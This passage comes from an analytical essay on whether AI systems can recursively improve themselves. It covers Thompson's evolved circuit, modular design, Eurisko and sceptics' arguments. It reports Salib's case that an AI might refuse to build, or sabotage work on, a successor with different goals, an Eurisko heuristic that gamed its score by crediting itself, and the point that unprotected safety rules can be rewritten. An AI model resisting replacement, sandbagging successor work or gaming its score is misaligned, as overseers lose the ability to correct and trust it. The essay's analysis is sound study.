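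This freedom made the circuit dependent on the conditions in which it evolved. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C that occurred during the search, but made errors when Thompson heated or cooled the chip beyond that range. When he moved the best circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent, and another 100 rounds of search restored perfect performance. In this paper Thompson expected chips to differ and planned to evolve circuits on about ten of them at once, but he had not yet tried it. People often say instead that the circuit failed on other chips.

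The experiment is good evidence that a search can benefit from a lower layer's physical properties without altering that layer, since no transistor changed. It is much weaker evidence that an AI could improve itself this way. The search ran on a separate computer, not on the evolved circuit, and Thompson had given that computer direct control of the cells. An ordinary program has no such control over its processor's circuits. The loss in performance also shows the benefit of hiding physical details behind interfaces.

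### Salib's objection that an AI may refuse

Thompson could see on a screen whether his circuit worked. Testing whether a new AI has the right goals is much harder, and Omohundro had expected an AI to care about those goals. Salib (2024), a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that a careful AI would often decide not to improve itself. People worry that a more capable AI might not share their goals and might push them aside, and an AI that considered building one would have the same worry. Salib uses words such as "want" and "fear" only as shorthand for how a goal-directed system would act.

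Suppose an AI makes paper clips, and its training rewarded it only for clips it made itself. If it trains a better AI the same way, the new one earns rewards only for its own clips, and the two compete for metal. The first AI could avoid this by giving both systems a single shared score, or by retraining itself instead of building a separate system. Salib thinks the danger would remain, because training doesn't reliably produce the goal it rewards.

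He cites an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open chests, each of which used up one key. There were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Similarly, an AI trained to make paper clips might come to value bending metal, while its successor might come to value casting it. The successor might make more clips, but the original would consider it a failure. The original couldn't simply transfer its real goals either, because they would be spread across billions of weights that it could not interpret.

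Salib's prediction depends on AIs gaining three abilities in a particular order: recognising this risk, then improving themselves, then giving an improved system the goals they intend. He expects this order because most people can understand the risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved the problem of goals. If the choice were up to the AIs, AI progress would then level off for a time around human ability while they waited for a solution. Salib adds that a small number of AIs might coordinate on waiting more easily than companies and countries do, perhaps by letting one another read their code.

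One reply is that many improvements carry little risk of changing an AI's goals. It could add memory, use a calculator, or make temporary copies of itself that stop when a task is done. People use calculators without worrying that their values will change. Salib grants that faster hardware is relatively safe, but notes that it might require a semiconductor factory, which would give people more chances to notice and intervene, and that running much faster could itself change an AI's priorities. He also argues that exact copies might compete if each one valued only its own output. An AI that cared about a result no matter who produced it would not have this problem, but Salib expects self-centred goals to be common because training rewards a system for what it does itself. His objection is more convincing for one large redesign than for a series of small, tested changes, though small changes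 could also gradually shift an AI's goals.

An AI might also accept the risk. People have continued to develop AI despite fearing a similar risk, partly because they expect competitors to continue. An AI that expected its developers to replace it soon might see little benefit in waiting. An AI that could ensure its successor shared its goals would have no reason to refuse, and Salib agrees that such an AI might gladly accept its own replacement. A Gödel machine would prove that its successor shared its goals, but current models have no comparable method.

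The objection is also much weaker when people decide whether to train a successor. Salib acknowledges that people could push AI beyond human ability without help from a self-improving AI. If a company decides to train a successor, an existing model's reluctance matters only if the model refuses to help or does the work badly. Even then, the company may be able to train the reluctance away or use another model.

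## The argument that modular design makes self-improvement easier

Engineers improving an AI system, or a system improving itself, must find changes that help without breaking what already works. Engineers usually add boundaries inside a system to make it easier to change. The sceptics saw these boundaries mainly as obstacles to improvement, but an AI could benefit from them too. If so, systems without clear parts are the hardest to improve.

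### The two watchmakers

The classic argument for building things from separable parts comes from Simon (1962). *The Architecture of Complexity* uses a story about two watchmakers to explain why so many complex things consist of parts within parts. Simon was an economist and one of the first AI researchers. The watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, each make watches with about 1,000 parts, and both often have to stop to answer the phone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds groups of ten parts that hold together, combines ten of these groups into a larger one, and combines ten of the larger ones into a watch. When Hora stops to answer the phone, only the group in progress falls apart.

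Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the phone rings while a watchmaker is adding any given piece. To finish an assembly of k pieces, the watchmaker must add k pieces in a row without a call. If p is the chance of a call, the average number of pieces the watchmaker has to handle, counting wasted ones, is:

N(k) = ((1 − p)⁻ᵏ − 1) / p

An assembly of ten pieces takes about 10.57 placements on average, counting repeated work. Hora needs 111 of these assemblies (100 small groups, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), or about 1,174 placements in all. Tempus needs a single assembly of 1,000 pieces, which takes about 2.3 million placements, or about 1,974 times as much work. At one placement a minute, Hora would finish a watch in about 20 hours, while Tempus would need more than four years of working day and night.

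Simon's estimate was about 4,000, roughly twice the exact figure. He reasoned that Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts per finished assembly, that each attempt takes 20 times as much work (100 parts instead of 5), and that Hora must finish 111 times as many assemblies. But 5 is the number of parts Hora loses when the phone rings. About nine in ten of Hora's attempts succeed and use all ten parts, so the average attempt uses about 9.6, and each of Tempus's attempts takes only about 10 times as much work. The error doesn't affect Simon's main point, and he warned readers not to take the number seriously as an estimate about biological evolution.

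The result depends heavily on how often the phone rings. If the chance of a call during each step were 0.1 percent, Tempus would do only about 1.5 times as much work as Hora. With no calls, Tempus would be slightly faster, because Hora needs 110 extra steps to join the groups. Modules therefore help most when attempts often fail, as they commonly do when someone changes a complicated system they only partly understand.

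The comparison is weaker for software, because a programmer who keeps a copy loses no earlier work when a change fails. But the programmer still has to find changes that help, and Simon thought separable parts made that easier too.

### Smaller searches and local tests

Simon gave the example of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who tries combinations at random can expect to test half of the 100¹⁰ possibilities, or 50 billion billion. If a fault makes each dial click at its correct setting, the burglar can set one dial at a time and needs only about 10 × 50 = 500 tries, because the burglar can now recognise partial success. Simon suspected that this example exaggerates the benefit for evolution, because it treats every arrangement as equally likely.

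Few real systems separate as neatly as the dials. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts affect one another weakly but not negligibly. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run is affected only by their overall condition.

He illustrated this with a perfectly insulated building. Thick walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room will be about equally warm after a few hours, but the rooms may still differ. After a few days, the whole building will be at nearly the same temperature. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the temperatures will change.

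Let rᵢⱼ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j for each degree of difference between them. If these rates are put in a table with cubicles from the same room listed next to each other, the large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is smaller than some small value ε. The smaller ε is, the more safely an engineer can study one block at a time. Simon noted that very few conceivable systems have this property, but that it is common in nature.

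*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023; first published in Japanese in 2018) applied the idea to AI. A nearly decomposable AI can divide the search for a better design into many searches that are orders of magnitude smaller. Some would look for a better version of one module, and others for a better way to connect the modules. The speed of improvement would then depend largely on how quickly the AI could predict whether a change would help.

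Suppose a programming agent's scaffold has a planner, a tool that finds relevant files and a routine that checks finished code, and the agent has written 20 versions of each. There are 8,000 combinations, and testing one on long programming jobs might take a day. But the agent could test the 20 file-finding tools in minutes on a list of old searches with known answers. Testing each module separately takes 60 short tests, plus a few long ones to check that the best versions work together, because the modules are only nearly independent. For example, a tool that finds more of the right files might return so much text that the planner plans less well.

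In a later online discussion, Yudkowsky also suggested that an AI whose components were more modular and locally testable than a human's might improve itself more easily, so rapid improvement could begin in a system that was in some sense less intelligent than a person. However, Takahashi pointed out that nobody had tested whether engineers could design human-level AI as a nearly decomposable system, or established whether the brain's wiring is nearly decomposable.

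### Improvement spread over many services

A modular system can improve without any single part rewriting itself. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) described advanced AI as a large collection of services, each of which does a limited job such as translating text or designing an aircraft part. Some services develop or test other services. Drexler argued that if AI can gradually automate all human tasks, it can gradually automate AI research, which consists of human tasks. Each advance would then speed up the research behind later advances.

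In a hypothetical modular system, one service writes training examples, another proposes network designs and a third evaluates new models. Better examples help train a better evaluator, which picks better designs, and one of those designs becomes the next example writer. Each service stays the same until the development process replaces it. The system gets better at improving itself, although no service has permission to change its own code.

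Drexler thought that this arrangement had practical advantages. A translation service doesn't need to include the tools for building AI systems. Developers can pool the experience of a whole fleet of self-driving cars instead of leaving each car to learn alone, and they can test a stable product thoroughly before releasing it. Drexler did not think an intelligence explosion was impossible, but he argued that agents that transform themselves were not on the shortest path to one, because they would be harder to build and would offer little benefit.

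If Drexler is right, the sceptics' premise that an AI's own software is slow to change matters much less, but their premises about chips still apply.

Four years after his original account, Drexler wrote in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but one large language model could now translate, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that this significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that a single general agent would be more complicated to build than a collection of services. But his central claim doesn't require the services to be different models. One model can write training data in one job and grade answers in another, and developers can use both results to train a separate successor. Drexler cited language models generating training data as a leading example of AI contributing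 to AI development. He added that strongly recursive improvement in basic research had not yet happened.

Drexler also acknowledged in the 2019 report that although programs were already searching for better network designs and training methods, people had to define what the programs searched through. He expected that work, and more fundamental innovations, to depend on human insight for some time.

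### Changing the division itself

Dividing a system into modules makes it easier to improve each module, but can make a better division harder to find. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) studied this problem in manufacturing companies. It distinguished knowledge of a product's components from knowledge of its architecture, meaning how the components fit together. An architectural innovation connects largely familiar components in a new way.

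One of Henderson and Clark's examples is a company that makes large ceiling fans. A better blade is an incremental innovation because it leaves the basic design unchanged. A portable fan is an architectural innovation. It still has a blade, a motor and controls, but the motor is now in the room with the user, and the sizes of the motor and blade and the weight of the housing affect one another in new ways. Central air conditioning would be a radical innovation because it needs new components and a new architecture. Henderson and Clark also described modular innovations, which replace the idea behind one component but keep the connections between components the same, as when a telephone maker replaces an analogue dialling device with a digital one.

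A leading company can lose to competitors over architectural innovations that look minor. In the mid-1970s, Xerox's competitors began to sell copiers that were much smaller and more reliable than Xerox's. The new copiers needed little new science, and Xerox had invented the core technology, but Xerox took almost eight years to produce a competitive machine and lost half its market share in the meantime. In the 1950s, engineers at RCA built a prototype portable transistor radio, but RCA saw little reason to pursue it. Sony entered the American market with small radios that used technology licensed from RCA.

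Henderson and Clark argue that once an industry settles on a dominant design, companies stop learning about other ways to arrange the components. Their knowledge of the architecture becomes part of their routines, where it is hard to notice and correct. An AI that improves itself module by module could have a similar problem. It could use local tests to choose the best file-finding tool, but not to determine whether it should have a separate file-finding tool at all.

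Machine translation went through this kind of change. For years, Google's system translated short phrases and used a separate component to check whether the result read naturally. In 2016 Google began replacing it with a single neural network trained on whole sentences. Improving the phrase lists would never have produced the new system, because it didn't use one. Henderson and Clark would presumably call this change radical, since the components changed too.

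The same difficulty affects the stack. Calculating with less precise numbers can make training much faster, but it may require new circuits, new libraries and changes to the training code all at once. Each change would help little on its own, so a search that changes one layer at a time might reject all of them.

This limit is probably less severe for an AI than for Xerox. An AI could try a different division into modules on a copy of itself, without reorganising departments or persuading managers. It would still have to rebuild many modules before it could tell whether the new division was better, so each attempt would take more work than swapping one part. Modular design therefore helps mainly with small, frequent improvements.

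### Weights that nobody designed

Much of a modern AI system's ability is in its weights, which nobody designed in modules. Training adjusts all the weights together to reduce the model's errors, and it usually does nothing to keep different abilities in separate parts of the network. A single weight may affect many abilities, each of which may depend on weights throughout the network.

Some people conclude that such a model can't improve itself in the way early writers on the subject imagined, by reading its own code, noticing a flaw and fixing it. A model with a trillion weights would need a million prompts of a million tokens each to read them all, even if each weight took up only one token, the unit in which models process text. Reading the numbers would not reveal what they do. If the model changed some of them, it would have to check that the change had not damaged another ability or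 altered its goals, and it could not limit this check to one part of itself because it has no clearly separate parts.

The main reply is that people routinely improve weights without understanding them. The weights are a bit like the machine code that a compiler produces from a program. The readable "source code" is the training code, the data and the description of the network's structure. These are ordinary files that an AI can edit to train a new model, without knowing what any particular weight does.

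Training works by small corrections. The computer runs the model on some examples, measures its error L, and calculates for each weight w whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error. It then changes every weight a little in the helpful direction:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The standard method finds all the corrections at once, using roughly three times the computation of running the model on the same examples. Testing a trillion weights one at a time would require running the model a trillion times.

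In terms of Simon's safe, every dial gives a signal even though the dials are not independent. The signal is much weaker than a click because it only shows which way to turn the dial slightly while the others stay about where they are, so training takes many rounds. But the signal lets a network get much of the benefit of separable parts without having any.

The sceptics are still right that opacity hinders self-improvement, but it doesn't prevent it. Opacity lengthens the generation time, because someone who understood a fault might correct it in seconds, without waiting for a training run. It also makes each new version harder to trust, because retraining improves only what the examples and scores measure, and nobody can inspect the new weights to make sure that nothing else changed.

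Editing a network directly may also become easier. AI systems learned to predict the shapes of proteins without simulating every step of folding, and they might similarly learn to predict what an edit to a network would do. Researchers can already change some behaviours by adding a chosen pattern of numbers to a network's internal activity. However, finding a useful edit usually takes examples of the desired behaviour and a lot of computation, so editing may be no more efficient than training.

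### A proposed introspection threshold

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) conjecture that a system can keep modifying itself recursively only if it starts with an adequate description of itself and can use that description to simulate its own operation. They call this requirement the introspection threshold.

The idea comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked in the 1940s how a machine could build another as complex as itself. He thought machines below some critical size could make only simpler machines, while larger ones could make equally or more complex ones. His self-reproducing machine carries a tape that describes the machine. It follows the description to build a new machine, then copies the tape and attaches the copy. Because the tape is both followed and copied, the description doesn't have to contain a description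 of itself, and so on forever. Programmers use the same trick to write programs that print their own source code.

Zhang and colleagues define an introspective self-improvement program as one that repeats these steps:

1. It reconstructs its own source code, e, from a stored description.
2. It simulates running e for at most T steps, an operation written f_T.
3. An evaluator, V, scores the result.
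4. A modifier, M, uses the score to write new source code, e′, which runs next.

In short, e′ = M(V(f_T(e))). A 1938 theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that programs with this kind of access to their own code can exist. Limiting T ensures that every simulation ends.

Zhang and colleagues then present three main results:

- **Completeness.** A program of this kind can reach any source code in a finite number of steps, and can rewrite every part of itself along the way.
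- **Necessity.** Any finite, self-contained system with complete directed self-modification must contain a description of its whole working body and a mechanism that reads and expands the description.
- **Incompleteness of foresight.** No procedure can decide correctly, for every possible successor, whether it performs above a given standard.

The proof of the completeness result uses a modifier that goes through every possible text in order and an evaluator that accepts every change. Any process that generates every possible text would eventually reach a better AI. The result therefore shows what the design allows with a suitable modifier, but gives no reason to expect improvement.

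The necessity result depends heavily on its definitions. "Complete directed self-modification" means that the system can compute and make any change to any region of its code, leave the rest unchanged, and remain able to do this again. This includes an empty change, which requires the system to be able to output its entire code. A finite text can't contain a complete copy of itself as a smaller part, so the system must generate its code from a stored description. "Self-contained" means that nobody supplies the system with its own code from outside, and "directed" means that the system computes its changes itself, though it may still receive rewards from outside.

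These assumptions exclude most routes to improvement that people discuss. If an operator gives a model access to its own weights, the system is no longer self-contained, and the theorem doesn't apply. Zhang and colleagues accept this but say that such a system is not autonomous, because it depends on outside support. They also exclude edits by an outside agent and random changes, although random changes combined with selection improved Thompson's circuit and produced the human brain. The definition also excludes systems that can change only some of their parts and systems that simply train a different model.

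The result also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. The weights file is outside the system if the system is only the running model. If the system is the whole computer, the disk may hold the weights, the training code and the program that loads them, which together could serve as the description. A company could then meet much of the requirement by changing file permissions.

The foresight result concerns all possible programs, so it doesn't prevent a system from testing a particular successor for a limited time. Zhang and colleagues limit their evaluator in this way, and engineers do much the same when they test new software.

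Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that current language models have crossed the threshold, and call what the models have "quasi-introspection". They cite an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than another model trained to predict it, which suggests the model has some special access to itself. But Song and colleagues found no such advantage when they tested 21 models on predicting their own judgements of grammar. Zhang and colleagues add that models can't normally read or control their own weights while running. They present this as an assessment of current designs, not a consequence of Kleene's theorem, and they state the threshold itself only as a conjecture.

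They also conclude that a system able to rewrite all of its code can't contain a permanently safe rule, because it could change the rule or the evaluator that protects it. This follows almost directly from the definition of complete self-modification, but it means that developers who want a safety rule to last have to enforce it from somewhere the system can't write to. A fixed layer could do this even if it didn't slow the system's improvement.

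## What the lack of a demonstrated self-improving system shows

Sceptics also point out that people have written programs since the 1940s, and for most of that time nobody demonstrated one that kept redesigning itself to great effect. They see little reason to expect one now. The strength of this argument depends on what people tried, how far they got, and whether any of their programs was capable enough to succeed.

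### AM and Eurisko

The best-known attempts were two programs by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. The first, AM (1976), explored mathematics. It began with basic concepts about sets and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb for deciding what to try next. Haase's *Discovery Systems* (1987) describes one that defines a new concept for the overlap when some but not all examples of one concept are also examples of another. AM found that some ways of factorising numbers were pairs, which led it to the prime numbers. By restricting addition to primes, it then arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

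AM's discoveries eventually dried up. Lenat thought this happened because its concepts had moved on while its heuristics stayed the same, so he wrote a second program, Eurisko, that could also discover heuristics. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) explains how. The program stored every heuristic as a record with labelled entries, or slots, just as it stored a number or a spaceship. A heuristic for changing records could therefore change other heuristics. In one case it went like this:

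1. A heuristic called H12 had often been useful. Another heuristic recommended generalising anything that often succeeded, so Eurisko scheduled an attempt to generalise H12.
2. H12 began with a quick test of whether it might apply, which required several conditions to hold at once. Eurisko replaced AND with OR, so that any one condition was enough.
3. The new version passed the quick test much more often but turned out to be relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it.
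4. Eurisko then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions.
5. It gave each rule only some chance of being followed, recorded the results, and kept that rule and a variant of another.

In the early 1980s, Eurisko was already editing the rules it used to improve itself, so the process was recursive by Ren and colleagues' definition.

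Eurisko's most famous success was in Traveller, a wargame in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a fixed budget. Most entrants in the 1981 US championship brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It also had a tiny ship that ordinary weapons could not hit, an idea from a simulated battle in which only a lifeboat survived. The fleet won. The organisers changed the rules, and in 1982 Eurisko won again with mostly fast, unarmoured ships. A heuristic from the first year, that nearly extreme designs usually work best, helped it quickly find a key ship for the second fleet, so one gain made the next one easier in a small way.

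After about every 12 hours of running, Lenat went through Eurisko's results, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded ones he liked. He gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40 percent, and thought neither could have won without the other. Still, the program's share of the work grew. Each record listed its creator, and according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*, all of them listed Lenat at the start, but more and more came to list a heuristic.

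Eurisko's results in other fields were mixed. It found a compact design for a three-dimensional chip component that computed two logical functions at once. In mathematics, it ran for about 500 hours and produced 200 interesting concepts, including 11 valuable heuristics, but Lenat reported no powerful heuristics specific to mathematics. Eurisko also searched its own code for places where a fast equality test could replace a slow one. The replacements occasionally helped, but most introduced bugs.

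Lenat had hoped that Eurisko would improve its control code too, the part that chooses what to work on, but every attempt caused bugs. One heuristic also quickly earned nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Lenat responded to these failures by adding a small protected layer that the rest of the program could not modify, because the heuristics could otherwise change all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard.

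### Why they stopped improving

Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), emphasize representation, the form in which a program stores its ideas. AM defined each concept with a short program in Lisp, a language with roots in mathematics, so a small change to one definition often produced another sensible concept. For example, replacing "set" with "list" in the definition of a set of sets gives a list of lists. But as AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, the same kinds of change mostly stopped working.

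Heuristics were harder still, because many had parts over a page long. Lenat made progress only after he divided the heuristics into many more slots, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. As Simon's argument about separable parts would suggest, Eurisko could usually change a piece of code sensibly if it was short and had a known purpose. But new subjects required new kinds of slot, about one for every seven heuristics Eurisko found.

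Kenneth Haase of MIT, who was rebuilding Eurisko as a program called Cyrano, considered this diagnosis correct but incomplete. In *Discovery Systems* (1986), he argues that a discovery program keeps going only if it can use what it produces as material for further discoveries. AM failed at this in its most important step, the move from sets to numbers. It made that move with a heuristic that replaced every item in a list with the symbol T, so that any two lists of the same length became identical. Lenat named the results "numbers". The heuristic worked by detecting a few simple differences between lists, so it could find nothing more in a row of identical Ts, and AM never used it again.

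By 1987 Lenat had a third explanation. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, which he wrote with Edward Feigenbaum, argues that programs need an enormous amount of general knowledge. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) asked why learning programs didn't "just keep on going" until they became generally intelligent. He answered that most learning happens at the edge of what one already knows, and Eurisko knew only a tiny fraction of what a six-year-old knows. He had therefore started Cyc, a project to enter common knowledge into a computer by hand. He expected it to learn mostly on its own from about 1994, but it didn't. The later success of models trained on huge amounts of text suggests that knowledge was as important as he thought, but that entering it by hand was the wrong way to supply it.

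Dietterich (1987) complained in *Lenat's AM program* that nobody had tested these explanations properly. He suspected that AM had simply been searching an area full of interesting concepts. A student, Weimin Shen, had already rediscovered many of them, from addition to logarithms, by applying a set of operations by brute force. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, had also found the program's techniques obscure. Lenat kept Eurisko's code private, but programmers found it in a public archive after his death in 2023. White_Flame reports in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that someone has since run Eurisko with almost no changes to the code, so researchers could now do some of the missing experiments.

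Eurisko is good evidence that a program's ability to edit its own heuristics is not enough for runaway improvement. It is much weaker evidence about a system with broad knowledge and real skill at programming, since Eurisko had neither.

A simple calculation shows how a program can improve itself for a while and then stop. Suppose each improvement leads, on average, to k further improvements of the same size. If k is less than 1, one initial improvement eventually produces a total of:

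1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

If each improvement a program makes to itself leads to k more on average, the total, counting the first, is 2 improvements when k is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99. If k stays at 1 or above, the total has no limit. If a program stalls, its k has fallen below 1, but it may be hard to tell whether a slightly better program would also stall. On the other hand, k probably falls as a program uses up the easy improvements, so a k that starts above 1 may not stay there.

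### Chollet's argument from science

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, that self-improving systems are already everywhere and don't explode. His examples included robots that help manufacture better robots and rich investors who use their money to make more. His main example was science, in which earlier discoveries provide tools and knowledge for later ones. He thought physics had advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950. He had made a similar argument in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), where he described scientific progress as linear even though the number of scientists was growing exponentially.

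Chollet's explanation was that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. As knowledge grows, scientists need longer training, specialise more narrowly and have more trouble coordinating. He expected a self-improving AI to meet bottlenecks of its own. He also argued that no individual can build an AI more intelligent than themselves, and that civilisation does this over a long time. He expected AIs to contribute to this shared process without escaping it.

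Yudkowsky answered Chollet point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk. He broadly agreed that recent scientific progress had been linear, but blamed this partly on human institutions and brains. A new scientist has to learn everything from the beginning, whereas an AI could copy what another AI knows. People also combine their abilities poorly. In 1999, for example, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands of players who discussed their moves online.

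Yudkowsky answered the general claim that complex systems don't grow exponentially by pointing to the world economy, which has grown exponentially because people find ways around bottlenecks. He added that feedback loops run at very different speeds. A nuclear explosion is a feedback loop in which neutrons split atoms, releasing more neutrons, and it ends in far less than a second. So the fact that most loops are slow doesn't show that a loop running inside a computer would be slow.

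The economic example refutes Chollet's claim that such growth doesn't happen, but it is weak evidence for an explosion, because an economy that grows by 3 percent a year takes about 23 years to double. Yudkowsky's other main example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself in three days to play the board game Go far better than any person. This shows that centuries of human effort don't set a limit for machines. But a computer can play millions of games of Go quickly and can always determine who won, while an AI researcher may have to wait weeks for a training run to finish.

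Yudkowsky expected such delays. He guessed that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster, progress might be only 50 times faster, because they would have to wait for experiments. They would still do 50 years of work in one year.

Science also differs from a self-improving AI because its discoveries don't give scientists better brains. A discovery in physics may give the next physicist a better instrument, but if AI systems do AI research, a discovery can improve the researchers themselves. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, summed up part of Chollet's essay as an argument that self-improving intelligence is impossible because humans don't recursively improve themselves. That summary is a little unkind, since Chollet also explains why bottlenecks appear. His evidence helps predict that AI research will run into bottlenecks too, but it can't show how quickly AI systems doing the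 research would get past them.

### Which past events are comparable

Yudkowsky had already argued for years with the economist Robin Hanson about which events to learn from. Their debate began on a blog in 2008. Yudkowsky expected that a single AI might improve so much within weeks or hours that it far surpassed everything else. Hanson also expected machine intelligence to make growth much faster, but across an economy of AIs and people trading with one another.

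Hanson preferred to rely on patterns that had already predicted other events well. The economy grew much faster after farming arrived and again after industry did, and both times the new methods spread to many people. Yudkowsky thought these cases left out the most important change, because human brains stayed the same throughout. He gave more weight to the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains are only about four times as large, and he attributed most of the gap in ability to better mental "algorithms". This suggests that a modest change in design can have enormous effects, although evolution took millions of years to make it.

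Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what Eurisko showed. Hanson accepted Lenat's view that AI learned slowly because it knew so little, and thought Cyc was promising. Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained words without understanding what they meant.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review, checks some of their predictions and gives Hanson a slight advantage overall. ("FOOM" was their word for a sudden, local takeoff.) Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. He also expected AI projects to use such different designs that they could hardly share improvements, but most came to use similar neural networks. He put far more weight on algorithms than on computing power, and guessed that a 1996 desktop computer might be able to run a human-level mind. Hanson expected more sharing and a greater role for hardware.

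These results make a sudden takeoff by one isolated machine less likely. They don't settle whether improvement can become self-sustaining, because that could happen across many companies at once. And farming, industry and the evolution of the brain didn't involve a researcher that could redesign and copy itself.

### How much the absence should change a forecast

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the disagreement easier to see. Let p be the probability someone gives to runaway self-improvement being possible, before considering the lack of a demonstration. Let d be the chance that, if it were possible, someone would have demonstrated it by now. If it is impossible, nobody will ever demonstrate it. The probability after taking the absence into account is therefore:

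p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose someone starts at 50 percent. If no AI has ever been capable enough to do AI research, a demonstration was very unlikely, so let d be 2 percent. The new probability is 0.49 / 0.99, or about 49.5 percent, so the lack of a demonstration barely changes the estimate. Now suppose instead that AIs as good as professional researchers have existed for years, and that many teams have given them computers and permission to improve themselves, but the gains have always tapered off. If d is 90 percent, the probability falls to 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9 percent.

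The number of failures matters less than whether the attempts could have succeeded. A thousand more programs like Eurisko might barely raise d. In 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms. Nobody had demonstrated a nuclear chain reaction, but this was weak evidence that one was impossible, because nobody had yet discovered that uranium atoms could split and release neutrons. Scientists discovered the splitting in 1938, and a team in Chicago produced a self-sustaining reaction in 1942.

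Perpetual motion machines are a better example for the sceptics. Inventors have tried to build them for centuries with adequate tools, and well-tested laws of physics explain why they fail. Nobody has found a comparable law against self-improvement.

The starting probability still matters. A sceptic who began at 10 percent would end at 9.8 percent in the first history and about 1 percent in the second. The first history describes the period before 2025 much better, so a sceptic at that time needed some reason for doubt other than the lack of a demonstrated system.

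### Four claims that the absence might support

People who cite the lack of a demonstrated self-improving system may be making any of four claims. The table shows what each claim predicts will happen once AI systems are good at AI research.

| Claim about runaway self-improvement | What people should then see |
|---|---|
| It is impossible | Gains always die out, however capable the AI and however much access it has |
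| It is not yet possible | Gains die out at first, but stop doing so when AI gets good enough |
| It is possible but slow | Gains continue, with months or years between rounds |
| It is possible but untried | Gains continue soon after someone gives a capable AI enough access and computing power |

Under all four claims, nobody would have seen runaway improvement before AI could do research. Someone who gave each claim a probability of 25 percent would therefore have no reason to change those numbers because of its absence up to that point. The absence is mainly evidence against a fifth claim, that a clever program on an ordinary computer could have begun runaway improvement decades ago. Yudkowsky's guess about the 1996 desktop made that claim seem more plausible than it does now.

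To tell the four apart, people have to watch what happens when capable systems try to improve themselves. In 2025 and 2026, programming agents rewrote their own scaffolds and then solved more test problems, and AI companies used their models to write much of the code, and do some of the research, for the next ones. These developments have made the strongest form of the sceptics' premise out of date, which was that no program had usefully redesigned itself or helped much to build a better one. Eurisko was an earlier, partial exception.

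Nobody has publicly shown a system that keeps improving itself over many rounds without human involvement, with each round making the next more productive. The claim that people haven't really tried is also partly true, since very few published experiments let a system change its own improvement procedure.

This narrower absence is only weak evidence, because systems that can do a substantial part of AI research are so new. It should become stronger if it lasts. Suppose that, if runaway improvement is possible with such systems, the chance of a public demonstration is 30 percent in each year they exist. Someone who initially gave runaway improvement a 50 percent chance of being possible should lower that to about 41 percent after one year without a demonstration, 26 percent after three and 14 percent after five. Secrecy would slow the decline, since a company might not announce a success.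 So would a belief that each round of improvement takes years, because slow improvement would not produce a visible takeoff in a short period.

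## How far a system can improve while its lower layers stay fixed

The sceptics' case depends most on the claim that an AI with unchanged chips can improve its software only up to a limit, which it reaches before it far surpasses people. Their opponents think the software can improve much further. Part of the disagreement comes from treating all obstacles as the same kind. A fixed layer could limit how capable the AI ever becomes, limit how fast it improves, or make everything take longer by a constant factor.

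Suppose an AI's first round of improvement takes 64 days, and each later round takes half as long as the one before because the AI has become better at the work. A fixed layer might change this pattern in the following ways.

| Effect of the fixed layer | Length of each round in days | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64, 32, 16, 8, 4 … | Improvement gets faster and faster |
| Constant factor of 3 | 192, 96, 48, 24, 12 … | The AI reaches the same levels, but takes three times as long |
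| Cap on rate | 64, 32, 20, 20, 20 … | Improvement continues, but rounds never take less than 20 days |
| Cap on level | 64, 32, 16, 8, 4 … | Each round adds less, and ability levels off |

If fixed lower layers slow improvement by a constant factor, people have more time to respond, but runaway improvement can still happen. Only a limit on how capable the system can become would end the improvement, and a limit far above human ability would give little support to the sceptics' case.

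### Schaul's argument for a ceiling

Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a very general argument in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024) that an agent's fixed elements limit how well it can eventually perform, however long it learns. Schaul divides an agent into fixed elements, such as its hardware and any code it can't modify; learned elements, such as its weights; and transient elements, which disappear when a task ends. Making a fixed element changeable can't lower that limit and may raise it, because the agent could always set that element back to what it was.

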